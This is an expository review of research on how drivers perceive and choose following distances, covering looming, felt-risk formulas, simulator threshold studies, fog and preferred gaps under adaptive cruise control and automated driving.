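At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the image of the car ahead grows by 0.3 degrees a second at 60 metres and by 1.1 degrees a second at 30 metres. This growth, called looming, is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so it is faint for a long time and then increases very quickly.

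In 1976 the psychologist David Lee pointed out that dividing the size of the image of the vehicle ahead by its rate of growth, a ratio he called tau, gives the time to collision. The vehicle's width cancels out, so the driver does not need to know the width, the distance or either car's speed. At 60 metres, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, 1.7 degrees divided by 0.29 degrees per second gives about 6 seconds, the same as dividing the distance by the closing speed.

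Tau, the size of the lead vehicle's image divided by the rate at which it grows, doesn't help drivers judge a gap when both vehicles travel at the same speed. The image doesn't grow, and dividing by zero gives no usable answer. Hosking and colleagues list this among the problems with using tau to explain how people follow other vehicles. Even for a driver five metres behind a lorry, the lorry's image is large but stays the same size until the lorry slows down.

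Drivers also cannot judge the time gap from looming, because the time gap depends on their own speed. A car 30 metres ahead looks the same size at 50 km/h as at 110 km/h, but the time gap is 2.2 seconds at the lower speed and 1.0 second at the higher. Drivers must judge their speed from other cues, such as how fast the road surface streams past. In the joystick experiment, people used information about their own speed to choose a gap, then relied mainly on the size and growth of the lead car's image to hold it.

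Andersen and Sauer's model of car-following, which Hosking and colleagues adapted, turns these cues into an equation:

acceleration = j × (1 ÷ θ − 1 ÷ θ′) + k × growth of θ

Here θ (theta) is the size of the image and θ′ is the size the driver would like it to be. The constants j and k set how strongly the driver responds to each cue, with k negative so that a growing image leads to braking. In steady following the growth is zero, and the driver only adjusts speed to bring the image to θ′. The equation works equally well whether θ′ corresponds to a gap of 2 seconds or half a second.

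Drivers are good at noticing looming once it starts. *Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula Based on Drivers' Perception-Action System* (Kondoh, 2019) describes an experiment in which eight men in a moving-base simulator followed another car at 100 km/h, starting 20 to 60 metres behind it. They rested a foot on the brake pedal and pressed it as soon as they noticed the gap closing. After subtracting each man's simple reaction time, about 0.44 seconds on average, Kondoh found that they noticed at about the same inverse of time to collision from every starting distance.

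If the car ahead brakes equally hard, a driver 20 metres behind should notice in about a third of the time that a driver 60 metres behind would need. But the closer driver also has only a third of the room and still needs the usual time to move a foot to the brake.

### A formula for felt risk

Kondoh also asked people how much riskier one traffic scene felt than another. In steady following, felt risk was proportional to the inverse of the time gap, so halving the time gap doubled the feeling. This was true whether Kondoh shortened the distance or raised the speed. When the cars were closing, felt risk was roughly proportional to the inverse of time to collision. Adding the two gives

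felt risk = a ÷ time gap + b ÷ time to collision

Values of a = 1 and b = 5 best fit the ratings of ten men, on a scale where steady following at 1.0 seconds scores 1. Kondoh describes the first term as latent risk, where nothing will happen unless the car ahead does something unexpected, and the second as manifest risk, where the cars will collide if both carry on as they are.

A driver travelling at 30 metres per second and steadily following a car 30 metres ahead has a time gap of 1.0 seconds and an infinite time to collision, so felt risk is 1 + 0 = 1. If the car ahead is instead 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, the time gap is 2.67 seconds and the time to collision is 8 seconds, so felt risk is 0.375 + 0.625 = 1. At 60 metres it rises to 1.33, so closing in on the slower car feels riskier at 60 metres than steady following does at 30.

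The two situations that score 1 require very different responses. A driver closing in from 80 metres who takes a second to respond still has 70 metres left, and can match the other car's speed by braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. The driver at 30 metres doesn't need to do anything yet, but if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, this driver must brake just as hard within one second. The formula describes what people feel, and they feel the same about both situations, even though the first is an easy problem they can see and the second is a hard one that hasn't happened yet.

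A simple sum describes the ratings only roughly, because it cannot reproduce how little faster closing raised them at the shortest time gaps. The men differed little in what they perceived but a good deal in when they braked. This suggests that close and distant followers see much the same thing but differ in what they will tolerate.

Engineers also combine the two measures. In *SEIDM* (2026), a car-following model for automated vehicles, the risk score is based on comparing the time gap and the time to collision each with a safe value. When the two results clearly disagree, the score uses the worse one.

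### Do drivers normally feel any risk?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether feelings of risk guide ordinary driving. According to the zero-risk theory of Näätänen and Summala (1974), drivers keep margins large enough that they feel no risk. They feel risk only when something pushes them past a margin, and the feeling serves as a warning. If the theory is right, drivers should rate every comfortable gap as "no risk", and their ratings should rise only when the gap becomes shorter than their usual margin.

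Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis proposes that drivers aim for a level of risk above zero. A driver who feels less risk than this target speeds up or moves closer, and one who feels more risk backs off. Wilde thought drivers made this comparison largely automatically but could become aware of it if asked. They should therefore report some risk at the gap they normally keep, and different gaps should feel different, because drivers need to sense changes in risk to keep it near their target.

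Ray Fuller earlier proposed a theory closer to zero-risk theory, but later argued that drivers regulate the difficulty of the task, meaning the demands of the road compared with their own ability. In a later version of this theory, drivers judge this difficulty by how much risk they feel. Ratings of difficulty and risk should then rise together as the gap shrinks, with neither staying at zero over a wide range of gaps.

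*Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* tested Fuller's idea by letting drivers decide how long to go without seeing the road. Drivers with longer time gaps chose to go longer without seeing it, and the same driver went longer when the gap happened to grow. This fits the idea that drivers trade one demand against another, but zero-risk theory could also explain it, since a longer gap leaves more margin to use up.

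The earliest rating studies varied speed, and their results conflicted. Fuller and colleagues showed people videos of roads at steadily increasing speeds, and their ratings of difficulty and felt risk rose steadily. Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter repeated the test in a simulator with the speeds in random order, and the ratings stayed low up to a certain speed and then rose. Showing the speeds in increasing order may have encouraged people to raise their rating a little each time.

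### Looking for the threshold

*Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) describes the equivalent experiment for following distance, which Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis first published in 2010. Forty people aged 19 to 30 drove along a simulated residential street behind another car at 50 km/h. They steered while the simulator, much like ACC (Level 1), held each of eight time gaps from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds for about three minutes, in random order. After each drive they rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort on seven-point scales.

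The ratings were nearly flat from 4.0 seconds down to about 2.0, then rose as the gap shortened further. On the right-hand side of the road, where these drivers normally drove, the time gap explained 33% of the variation in felt risk between 2.0 and 0.5 seconds, but only 3% at longer gaps. The pattern was similar when they drove on the left. As Lewis-Evans points out, a gap of 0.5 seconds was no harder or more dangerous than any other in this experiment, because the lead car kept a constant speed and the simulator held the gap. People disliked it anyway, which suggests they were reacting as they had learned to in real driving.

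The drivers were also less worried about themselves than about others. Lewis-Evans asked them how many crashes they would have if they followed at a given distance every day for two months, and how many a driver just like them would have. As the gap shrank, their estimate for the other driver rose much faster than their estimate for themselves.

Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, tested the same eight gaps on 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. The ratings again began to rise between 2.0 and 1.5 seconds at all three speeds. On a separate category scale, the students on average judged gaps of 2.0 seconds or more "harmless", 1.0 seconds "unpleasant" and 0.5 seconds "dangerous". They judged 1.5 seconds unpleasant at 50 km/h but harmless at the higher speeds, perhaps because the simulated road looked like a country road, where 50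 km/h seems oddly slow.

Steps of half a second are coarse: at 150 km/h each one is about 21 metres. Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, therefore borrowed a method from hearing tests. The simulator lengthened or shortened the gap in steps of 0.5 seconds until the driver said "now", then went over that stretch again in steps of 0.1. Of the 38 drivers, 18 reported when the gap began or ceased to feel risky, and 20 reported when it ceased or began to feel comfortable. These were the average thresholds, with standard deviations in brackets:

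| Speed | Risk threshold | Comfort threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.91 s (0.63) | 1.71 s (0.73) |
| 100 km/h | 1.93 s (0.55) | 1.65 s (0.69) |
| 150 km/h | 1.82 s (0.59) | 1.71 s (0.70) |

Speed made no significant difference to the risk threshold in seconds, although the threshold in metres nearly tripled, from 26 metres at 50 km/h to 76 metres at 150 km/h. People seem to judge a gap by something close to its length in seconds, even though nobody had told these drivers that the gaps changed in seconds.

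Participants differed widely in how many seconds they needed. If the thresholds followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the risk group at 50 km/h would fall between 1.3 and 2.5 seconds. But someone with a short threshold at one speed usually had a short one at the others (correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9). All six average thresholds were longer than 1.5 seconds, the "Normal" setting on the Lincoln described earlier.

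The thresholds are less exact than the 0.1-second steps suggest. Drivers generally reported a change at a longer gap when the gap was shrinking than when it was growing, and the published figures average the two. The risk threshold was also slightly longer than the comfort threshold, which would mean that people can feel at risk while still comfortable. The difference was not significant, and Siebert and colleagues suspect that noticing when a feeling of risk appears is a different task from noticing when comfort disappears.

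### Do the results favour zero-risk theory?

Both of Siebert's teams think drivers start to feel risk only when the gap falls below a threshold, and Lewis-Evans interprets the 2010 results in a similar way. In the 2014 experiment, most of the 33 students reported no risk at 4.0 seconds: 21 at 50 km/h, 24 at 100 km/h and 18 at 150 km/h. The 2017 paper adds that if all gaps above the threshold feel the same, a driver cannot use the feeling of risk to choose among them. A driver whose target was below the threshold, where the feeling of risk rises steeply as the gap shrinks, would have to either like a lot of risk or control the gap very precisely.

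The first of these findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wilde's theory predicts some felt risk at the gap a driver normally keeps, and few people normally keep a 4-second gap in traffic. A driver with a target risk above zero could feel no risk at 4 seconds and want to move closer. Between 9 and 15 of the 33 students also reported some risk at that distance, which strict zero-risk theory would not predict.

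Ratings can also stay flat and then climb steeply without a threshold. In Kondoh's formula, felt risk in steady following is 1 divided by the time gap, so it rises by only 0.25 as the gap shrinks from 4.0 to 2.0 seconds, but by 1.5 as it shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds. On a seven-point scale whose lowest mark is "no risk", many people would give the lowest mark to everything above 2 seconds, and the average would look flat. The 2017 method cannot show whether a threshold exists either, because a driver who may only say "now" will produce one in the data even if the feeling grows smoothly.

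Ratings on a finer scale suggest that felt risk rises smoothly as the gap shrinks. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012) had 27 drivers rate felt risk from 0 to 100% while a simulator kept them at various distances behind another car at 80 km/h. In clear weather, the average rating was 8% at a time gap of 3.6 seconds and 39% at 0.7 seconds. The rating was therefore about five times as high at a fifth of the gap, as Kondoh's formula predicts. At 0.3 seconds it was 69%, which is lower than the formula predicts, though ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise.

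The gaps drivers choose themselves are a better test of zero-risk theory, which says drivers should stop closing the gap before they feel any risk. Lewis-Evans's drivers also set their own gap in one drive on each side of the road, with instructions to follow as closely as possible while still feeling comfortable. They averaged 1.78 seconds on the right and 1.67 on the left. Those who chose shorter gaps reported more risk at them, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.49. This seems to count against the theory, but the instructions encouraged drivers to go right up to their limit. When Siebert and colleagues instead asked for the distance people would keep in real life, the averages were 3.1, 3.0 and 4.0 seconds at the three speeds, well within the range where most of them felt no risk. These drivers could not overtake and had no reason to hurry.

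Drivers probably feel very little risk in ordinary following, as Näätänen and Summala thought. Whether they feel none at all is important for the theory, but it hardly affects how ACC should be designed. Under any of these theories, adding half a second to the gap makes a big difference to a driver following at 1 second and almost none to a driver following at 3 seconds.

### Simulators and real roads

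All the thresholds above come from simulators, and they seem too long for real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports an average gap of 1.42 seconds in everyday motorway driving. If the comfort thresholds in the table applied on the road, the average motorway driver would be uncomfortable most of the time.

In *Comparing the Perception of Critical Longitudinal Distances*, Purucker, Rüger and colleagues tested whether the same time gap seems equally critical in real and virtual settings. Three groups of 30 people rated gaps of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 seconds while driving at 50 km/h. One group drove on a test track, one used a moving-base simulator, and one drove a real car on a test track while wearing a headset that showed a virtual road. Shorter gaps seemed more critical in all three settings, but the same gap tended to seem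 more critical in the two virtual ones. The difference from the test track was clear for the headset but not statistically significant for the moving-base simulator (p = 0.15), which is closer to what the threshold experiments used.

Simulators probably exaggerate how critical a gap feels, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The shape of the curve and the differences between people are more likely to carry over to real roads than the 2-second mark. The finding that speed makes no difference is also in some doubt, because Purucker and colleagues cite road measurements in which gaps were longer at low speeds and settled at about 1.25 seconds above 54 km/h.

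### What drivers think their gap is

On real roads, people feel comfortable at gaps that leave them very little time. In *Minimum and comfortable driving headways*, Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001) had drivers follow a car at 50 to 100 km/h, keeping either the minimum safe distance or a comfortable, normal one. The drivers, who had no ACC, kept a roughly constant time gap as speed changed. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017) reports that the minimum gap was 0.7 seconds or less and the comfortable gap was under 1 second. German traffic law treats gaps below 0.9 seconds as endangering others.

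Many of these gaps were too short for the drivers' own reactions. There was no significant relationship between a driver's minimum gap and how fast that driver could brake when fully alert, so there was no clear sign that people with slow reactions left more room. If anything, the test overstated how quickly the drivers would react on the road, since few people are fully alert for a whole journey.

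The drivers also misjudged the gaps they were keeping, particularly in seconds. Their estimates in metres or car lengths implied much shorter gaps than their estimates in seconds, and were closer to the truth. This is a problem for road authorities, who usually advise a 2-second gap, because a driver at 0.9 seconds may believe the gap is 2. *Learning headway estimation in driving*, a later study on real roads, tried to train people to keep a gap of 1 or 2 seconds on request because drivers were poor at it.

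Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap accurately, so its following distance can seem wrong to a driver who has long misjudged gaps. If a driver who thinks a 0.9-second gap is 2 seconds long selects a true 2-second setting, the car will drop back to more than twice the distance the driver expected.

### Fog

In fog, how safe a gap feels can differ greatly from how safe it is. White and Jeffery's 1980 motorway measurements showed that drivers moved closer together when visibility fell below 200 metres. At 150 metres, about 30% of vehicles were within 2 seconds of the one ahead, roughly two and a half times the usual share. Several researchers have called this behaviour irrational or irresponsible.

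Saffarian and colleagues simulated fog so thick that the car ahead disappeared at about 35 metres. In the automated drives, the simulator controlled the distance, as ACC would, and people only steered. Their average ratings of risk were:

| Distance at 80 km/h | Time gap | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.3 s | 69% | 72% |
| 16 m | 0.7 s | 39% | 47% |
| 21 m | 0.9 s | 36% | 42% |
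| 26 m | 1.2 s | 20% | 28% |
| 31 m | 1.4 s | 23% | 31% |
| 81 m | 3.6 s | 8% | 38% |
| 161 m | 7.2 s | 5% | 38% |

In clear weather, drivers generally felt better with more distance. In fog, the feeling of risk was lowest at 26 metres, where the car ahead was still visible, and rose again once it vanished. The rise, from 28% to 38%, was modest and only just statistically significant. The effect was clearer in steering. People moved the wheel about twice as fast at 161 metres as at 21, apparently because they could no longer use the car ahead to see where the road went. When they controlled the distance themselves, they averaged 26 metres in fog and 59 in clear weather.

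Drivers also have practical reasons to stay close. Saffarian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in fog responded faster when they followed closely, because they could see the outline of the car ahead better. They conclude that drivers should slow down in fog rather than drop back.

The braking formula partly supports them. If both cars brake equally hard and the follower responds in 1.0 seconds, 22 metres is enough at 80 km/h, so 26 metres is just enough. But stopping from that speed takes 53 metres, assuming the same delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who can see only 35 metres will therefore hit anything stationary in the road, whatever the gap to the car ahead. One participant reasoned this way, drove at about 40 km/h, and ended up 4.5 kilometres behind. This drive may have been the safest in the experiment, but the researchers had to leave it out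 of the analysis.

Drivers usually complain that long gaps under adaptive cruise control (ACC) are irritating. A driver who feels this way in clear weather may find the same gap frightening in fog, because they cannot see a vehicle ahead to follow.

### Why experience does not correct the error

Drivers who follow too closely seldom find out that the gap is unsafe, because the car ahead seldom brakes hard and an alert driver often copes when it does. They therefore get little of the feedback that usually improves people's everyday judgments. Suppose that once in every 2,000 trips, the car ahead brakes hard while the driver is looking away. Someone who makes two trips a day would go almost three years, on average, between such events, and every uneventful trip would seem to confirm that the gap was safe.

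When following closely does have bad consequences, they are usually mild. Lewis-Evans reports that rear-end crashes made up 10% of injury crashes in New Zealand in 2007 but only 1.6% of fatal ones. The rewards for following closely, such as keeping other cars from cutting in, are small but frequent.

A driver can learn a margin thoroughly without learning whether it is safe. Summala compares such margins to personal space. People notice at once when a stranger stands too close, but they didn't work out that distance from the chance of being attacked. Similarly, a gap feels wrong to drivers when it is shorter than the one they are used to.

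Lewis-Evans found no difference in ratings between drivers who had driven more than 10,000 kilometres and those who had driven less, and suggests that people acquire these thresholds early. The experienced group had held a licence for only six and a half years on average, so the result suggests that the first few years of driving do very little to correct the thresholds, but it is weak evidence about a lifetime of driving.

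### Do close followers cope better in an emergency?

Drivers who follow closely might still be right that a short gap is safe for them, if they brake as skilfully as van Winsum and Heino's simulator results suggested. The Federal Highway Administration tested this with cooperative ACC, in which cars also exchange data by radio to respond to one another sooner.

In a simulator, 93 drivers first followed a car manually at the closest distance they might ever keep. The researchers classed 57 of them as close followers and 36 as distant followers, using a cutoff of 0.91 seconds. They then assigned each driver a cooperative adaptive cruise control gap of either 0.6 or 1.1 seconds, regardless of the driver's preference, in a line of cars travelling at 70 mph. After about 20 minutes, the first car in the line braked at nearly 10 metres per second squared. The system braked at only 3.9 metres per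 second squared, so the driver had to supply the rest of the braking.

Most of the drivers crashed into the car ahead. Crashes were more common at the shorter assigned gap, with 35 of 44 drivers (80%) crashing at 0.6 seconds and 30 of 49 (61%) at 1.1 seconds. Crash rates did not differ significantly between drivers who preferred to follow closely (68%) and those who preferred to keep farther back (72%). Drivers at the shorter gap braked about two seconds sooner, perhaps because they were more on edge or saw the danger loom faster, but this did not make up for the lost distance.

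Gap preference also made no significant difference to how soon drivers braked. Once they started braking, those who preferred longer gaps tended to reach full braking faster, in 1.3 seconds rather than 2.1, although the difference narrowly missed significance. This trend conflicts with van Winsum and Heino's finding, but the tasks differed, since these drivers had to step in after the car had controlled its own speed for 20 minutes.

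The emergency was so severe that 70% of all the drivers crashed, which made differences in skill hard to detect. A milder emergency might have revealed a difference between the groups. The researchers nevertheless conclude that designers could base a single gap, or a set of gaps, on the physics of the vehicles rather than on each driver's preference. That may be reasonable for preventing crashes, but a driver whose threshold is 2.5 seconds would still feel too close on every journey at 1.1 seconds.

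## How the preferred gap changes when the car keeps it

In most of the simulator experiments below, people wanted a longer gap, or more cautious driving in general, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. There is less evidence from real roads, and it points less clearly in that direction. An automated car could copy the gap its driver normally keeps, but that works only if people want the same gap whether or not they are driving.

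### Why people might want more room

Drivers who see brake lights ahead know when they will brake. When the car controls the gap, they see it shrink and have to wait to find out whether the car will respond. For this reason, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, expected people to want an automated car to drive more defensively than they drive themselves. They added that someone who has been reading or looking away may be slow to step in. Some researchers call these problems a "loss of controllability".

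If a driver supervising ACC waits to see whether it will brake before stepping in, the delay adds directly to the time gap the car needs. Suppose a driver responds in 1.0 seconds and likes to follow at 1.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of half a second. Giving ACC half a second to act uses up this margin. Restoring it takes a gap of 2.0 seconds, which is 15 metres longer at 30 metres per second. Wanting a longer gap with ACC can therefore be sensible, at least for someone who doesn't yet trust it to brake.

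On this reasoning, people should want longer gaps at higher levels of automation, since a person reading at Level 3 needs more time to step in than one steering at Level 1. But Saffarian and colleagues expected the people in their fog experiment to feel less risk when the simulator kept the distance, because following would take less physical and mental effort. If they were right, people might accept a shorter gap.

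Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, tried to isolate the effect of control by showing traffic videos to 96 drivers and telling half to imagine driving and the other half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly higher speeds, but the two groups did not differ significantly in following distance. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the presence and utilization policy of a dedicated lane*, cite this experiment as evidence that people take fewer risks, and may choose longer gaps, when they hand control to an automated system. The experiment involved no automated system, and its following-distance result gives that claim little support. However, imagining that someone else is driving is probably much less unsettling than actually giving up control.

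### Letting people set the gap

*From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for ACC (Level 1). Twenty-eight people drove a simulator manually, then set the time gap they would like ACC to keep, and finally chose one of three available settings. They generally wanted ACC to keep a longer gap than they had kept themselves.

The size of the difference depended on the driver's average manual gap, conscientiousness, and self-reported "dissociative" driving style (roughly, a tendency to drive inattentively). The link with the manual gap may be partly regression to the mean, since a driver who happened to follow unusually closely in the first drive would probably have left more room in the second, with or without ACC.

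Drivers felt less safe when the available settings did not match the gap they wanted, and Saljoqi and colleagues think this discourages people from using automated vehicles. Settings that are too short are presumably the main problem, since too long a gap is more likely to annoy drivers than frighten them. Trust in automated vehicles still rose with exposure to ACC, and a driver can learn that ACC works while still disliking following so closely.

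Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) studied a higher level of automation in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Fourteen people drove along a simulated motorway in a car body on a moving base. They then rode in automated mode and used a touchscreen to adjust how the car accelerated, overtook and followed until the ride felt comfortable and acceptable. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the middle of the lane, and kept longer time gaps.

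Some of these differences don't reflect people's preferences. A computer steers down the middle of a lane more steadily than a person does, and people couldn't change how steadily this one steered. They could adjust the following distance, so the longer gap is better evidence of what they prefer.

Shah and colleagues describe the automated style as often "inversely related" to the manual one. They gave each drive standardised scores for speed, smoothness, lane position and gap, and for most people the two sets of scores pointed in opposite directions. If the scores for both drives are measured from one shared average, a shift by everyone in the same direction is enough to put each person's two drives on opposite sides of it. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the boldest drivers wanted the most cautious automated driving.

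Razmi Rad and colleagues found a much smaller difference in a motorway simulator experiment. The 48 participants could switch freely between manual driving and an automated mode meant to represent Levels 4 and 5, with headway settings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Among headways of 1.5 seconds or less, manual headways were 0.086 seconds shorter, or about 2.4 metres at 100 km/h. When the researchers included headways of up to 3 seconds, their final model contained no effect of who was driving.

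The longest automated setting was 1.5 seconds, which the researchers chose with road capacity in mind, whereas people driving manually could leave as much room as they liked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much room people want from an automated car. It does suggest that the type of lane matters, because automated following was about 0.16 seconds closer in a lane reserved for automated vehicles than in ordinary lanes.

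### A result that seems to point the other way

Li and colleagues' Level 3 driving simulator experiment appears to contradict the other studies. Male students first drove manually and chose a comfortable following distance ten times. The simulator then followed at five preset distances, and after each trial the students said whether they had felt any discomfort. The researchers grouped the students by how cautious they said they were and estimated the distance at which each group would report discomfort half the time.

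| Self-described style | Average manual distance | Discomfort in half of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 23.5 m | 22.7 m |
| Neutral | 42.8 m | 40.8 m |
| Cautious | 66.3 m | 60.0 m |

In every group, the discomfort threshold was 4 to 10% shorter than the distance drivers kept when driving manually. Li and colleagues conclude that an automated car can follow slightly more closely than its driver would and still not cause discomfort.

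The raw answers fit a different view, that people want more room from an automated car than they leave themselves. At 23 metres, half a metre less than their own average, the confident students reported discomfort in 21 of 50 trials. At 28 metres they reported it in 6, and at 33 metres in none. A gap at the threshold still draws complaints in half the answers, so it is not one that people are happy with. However, the experiment tested few students and few distances.

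### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Several experiments have tested a whole driving style rather than a gap. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulator made from a projection screen and a gaming wheel. In a second session, they rode through some of the same situations in four fully automated cars: one drove aggressively, one defensively, one replayed the student's own driving and one replayed another student's. The students did not know that their own driving was included. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of events so that students could not recognise their recording from its surroundings.

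The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They usually preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but their guesses had little relation to how they actually drove. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. This fits the earlier finding that drivers misjudge their own gaps.

The measure of defensiveness averaged following distance, headway, the room people left when changing lanes, and their speed and braking at junctions. A student could therefore prefer a more defensive car mainly because of how it took corners, rather than the gap it kept.

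Vasile and colleagues tested the idea on a real motorway near Stuttgart, with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance. Participants drove as they normally would on the way out, then drove back the way they would like a Level 3 car to drive. The researchers scored each half from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, time spent over the speed limit, the median time gap and the share of time spent at gaps below 1 second. The average scores, 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the desired style, did not differ significantly.

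This is the best evidence here that people want a car to drive as they do, because it comes from real traffic. Its obvious weakness is that the people demonstrating their ideal automated car were still working the pedals themselves. If people want more room because they have lost control, asking them to demonstrate their preference while in full control is likely to miss it. Basu and colleagues had warned that people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven.

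In the second half of the Stuttgart study, the same people sat in the passenger seat of a car that the researchers presented as Level 3, though it was actually a Level 2 system supervised by a safety driver. The car drove defensively, with gap settings between 1 and 2 seconds. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 23 people whose own driving style was similar rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, and the 19 who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. The researchers found no relationship between safety ratings and the difference in style.

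The researchers take the comfort ratings to mean that people prefer their own driving style. But none of the passengers drove clearly more cautiously than the car, so the study could not show how people would react to a car that followed too closely for their taste. Brisk drivers found the cautious car somewhat less comfortable, though they felt no less safe in it. The link between driving style and comfort was weak, and 26 of the 42 participants named the car's defensive style as one they would want at Level 3.

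The two studies also tested people's knowledge of their own driving in different ways, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether people know how they drive. In Stuttgart, people who called themselves sporty did drive in a sportier way. But someone can know that they drive faster than most people and still not recognise their own driving from the passenger seat. The Stuttgart drivers seemed partly aware of this, because they expected a passenger to rate their driving as more dynamic (2.90 on a five-point scale) than they rated it themselves (2.62).

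Earlier studies disagree on whether people want an automated car to drive as they do. According to the review by Vasile and colleagues, two found that defensive and aggressive drivers alike preferred a defensive car, while a third found this only for defensive drivers. Griesche and colleagues (2016) found that people preferred their own style. Even the students in the experiment by Basu's team made an exception for lane changes, where they preferred a more aggressive car.

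### Speed, fog and lorries

Siebert and colleagues found that people's thresholds in seconds stayed much the same at different speeds, both in manual driving and with ACC. *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving* (Siebert and Wallis, 2019) tested whether this holds when people neither steer nor use the pedals. Thirty-five students, with an average age of 22, sat in a simulator that drove itself behind another vehicle at 50, 100 or 150 km/h. It kept ten different time gaps, from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds, in clear weather, in light fog, and behind a lorry.

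Each of the 90 combinations lasted ten seconds. The students rated how comfortable the gap felt by pushing or pulling a lever, from 0% (uncomfortable) through 50% (neutral) to 100% (comfortable). They needed about five seconds to find the right position, so the researchers used only the last five.

The table gives the shortest gap at which the median rating was above neutral. The last column applies the braking formula to two cars, assuming that the follower responds in 1.0 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 8.

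| Speed | Clear weather | Fog | Behind a lorry | Gap needed behind a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s | 1.6 s |
| 150 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |

As speed rises, people tolerate a shorter gap in seconds, even though the physically required gap gets longer. In clear weather, the students were slightly more cautious than the formula at 50 km/h, but at 150 km/h they accepted about half the gap it requires. The tolerated distance doubled from 21 to 42 metres, but a car travelling three times as fast needs far more than twice the distance. Setting the gap by comfort alone would therefore make the car least safe at high speeds, where crashes are most severe.

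These figures mark the point where discomfort ends, although the study's title calls the distances "preferred". At 50 km/h in clear weather, the median rating was 51% at 1.5 seconds and 73% at 4.0 seconds. At 150 km/h, it was 51% at 1.0 second and 97% at 4.0 seconds. If free to choose, the students would presumably have taken far longer gaps at every speed than those in the table. They had no journey to finish and nobody was cutting in, so a long gap had no drawback for them.

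Poor visibility made people want a longer gap, but only up to a point. The extra second in fog at 50 km/h is uncertain, because the median rating at 2.0 seconds was 49.9%, just below neutral. At 150 km/h in fog, ratings stopped improving much beyond 1.5 seconds. The median stayed between 56% and 65% from that gap upwards, while in clear weather it climbed steadily. The fog limited visibility to 200 metres, so the car ahead was still visible at 4.0 seconds, or 167 metres. But people may have worried about losing sight of it, as drivers seemed to in the much thicker fog that Saffarian and colleagues simulated.

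People may have wanted more room behind the lorry because it hid the road ahead or because it was bigger than the car. In some studies of manual driving, people followed lorries more closely than cars, while in others they left more room.

Siebert and Wallis point out that unease about losing control to automation would not explain the effect of speed, since it should make people want more room at all speeds. Their thresholds at all three speeds were also shorter than the comfort thresholds of about 1.7 seconds with ACC, the reverse of what the loss-of-control explanation predicts. However, the two methods differed too much for this comparison to be strong evidence, since the ACC drivers reported when comfort appeared or vanished and had no neutral position to choose.

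The type of road may matter more than the automation. The students were on a city street at 50 km/h, a rural road at 100 and a motorway at 150, so we cannot tell the effect of speed from that of the surroundings. Showing that automation changes the effect of speed would require testing the same people on the same roads in both manual and automated driving. Razmi Rad and colleagues found the opposite trend, with headways about 0.14 seconds longer for every extra 10 km/h. But they combined manual and automated driving, and they measured the headways people kept rather than how comfortable people found them.

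### What automated following does to manual gaps

The manual gap, used so far as a fixed yardstick, may itself change after automated driving. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, had people drive a moving-base simulator on urban roads at up to 40 mph. After a first manual drive, the simulated car followed another car by itself for several minutes, at a gap of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, and then handed back control. During automation, one group watched the road, as at Level 2, and the other played a touchscreen game, as at Level 3. The analysis covers 28 drivers.

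Drivers kept an average gap of 3.78 seconds before any automation and about 2.7 seconds afterwards. The gap shrank by 1.25 seconds after automated following at 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds after automated following at 1.5 seconds. It also shrank more if there was a car in front when drivers took over.

The overall drop is hard to interpret. Drivers always started with a manual drive in an unfamiliar simulator, and the 3.78-second gap they kept is far longer than most people leave on real roads. They might have shortened the gap later because they got used to the simulator, and no group drove manually throughout to rule this out. The difference of about a third of a second between the two automated settings is better evidence, because the researchers varied the order of those settings.

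Although 84% of drivers disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance at 0.5 seconds, they followed more closely after experiencing that gap than after the longer one. They still left about 2.5 seconds, so they weren't copying the car, but their idea of a normal gap seems to have shifted. The group playing the game changed as much as the group watching the road, but with 15 and 13 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

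Other studies have had mixed results. Louw and colleagues cite two in which people also followed more closely after highly automated driving, one in which experienced ACC users kept longer gaps, and one in which ACC made no difference. If the effect is real, each spell of close automated following could shorten the gap an owner keeps when driving manually, and a car that learns its gap from that driving would then learn the shorter one.

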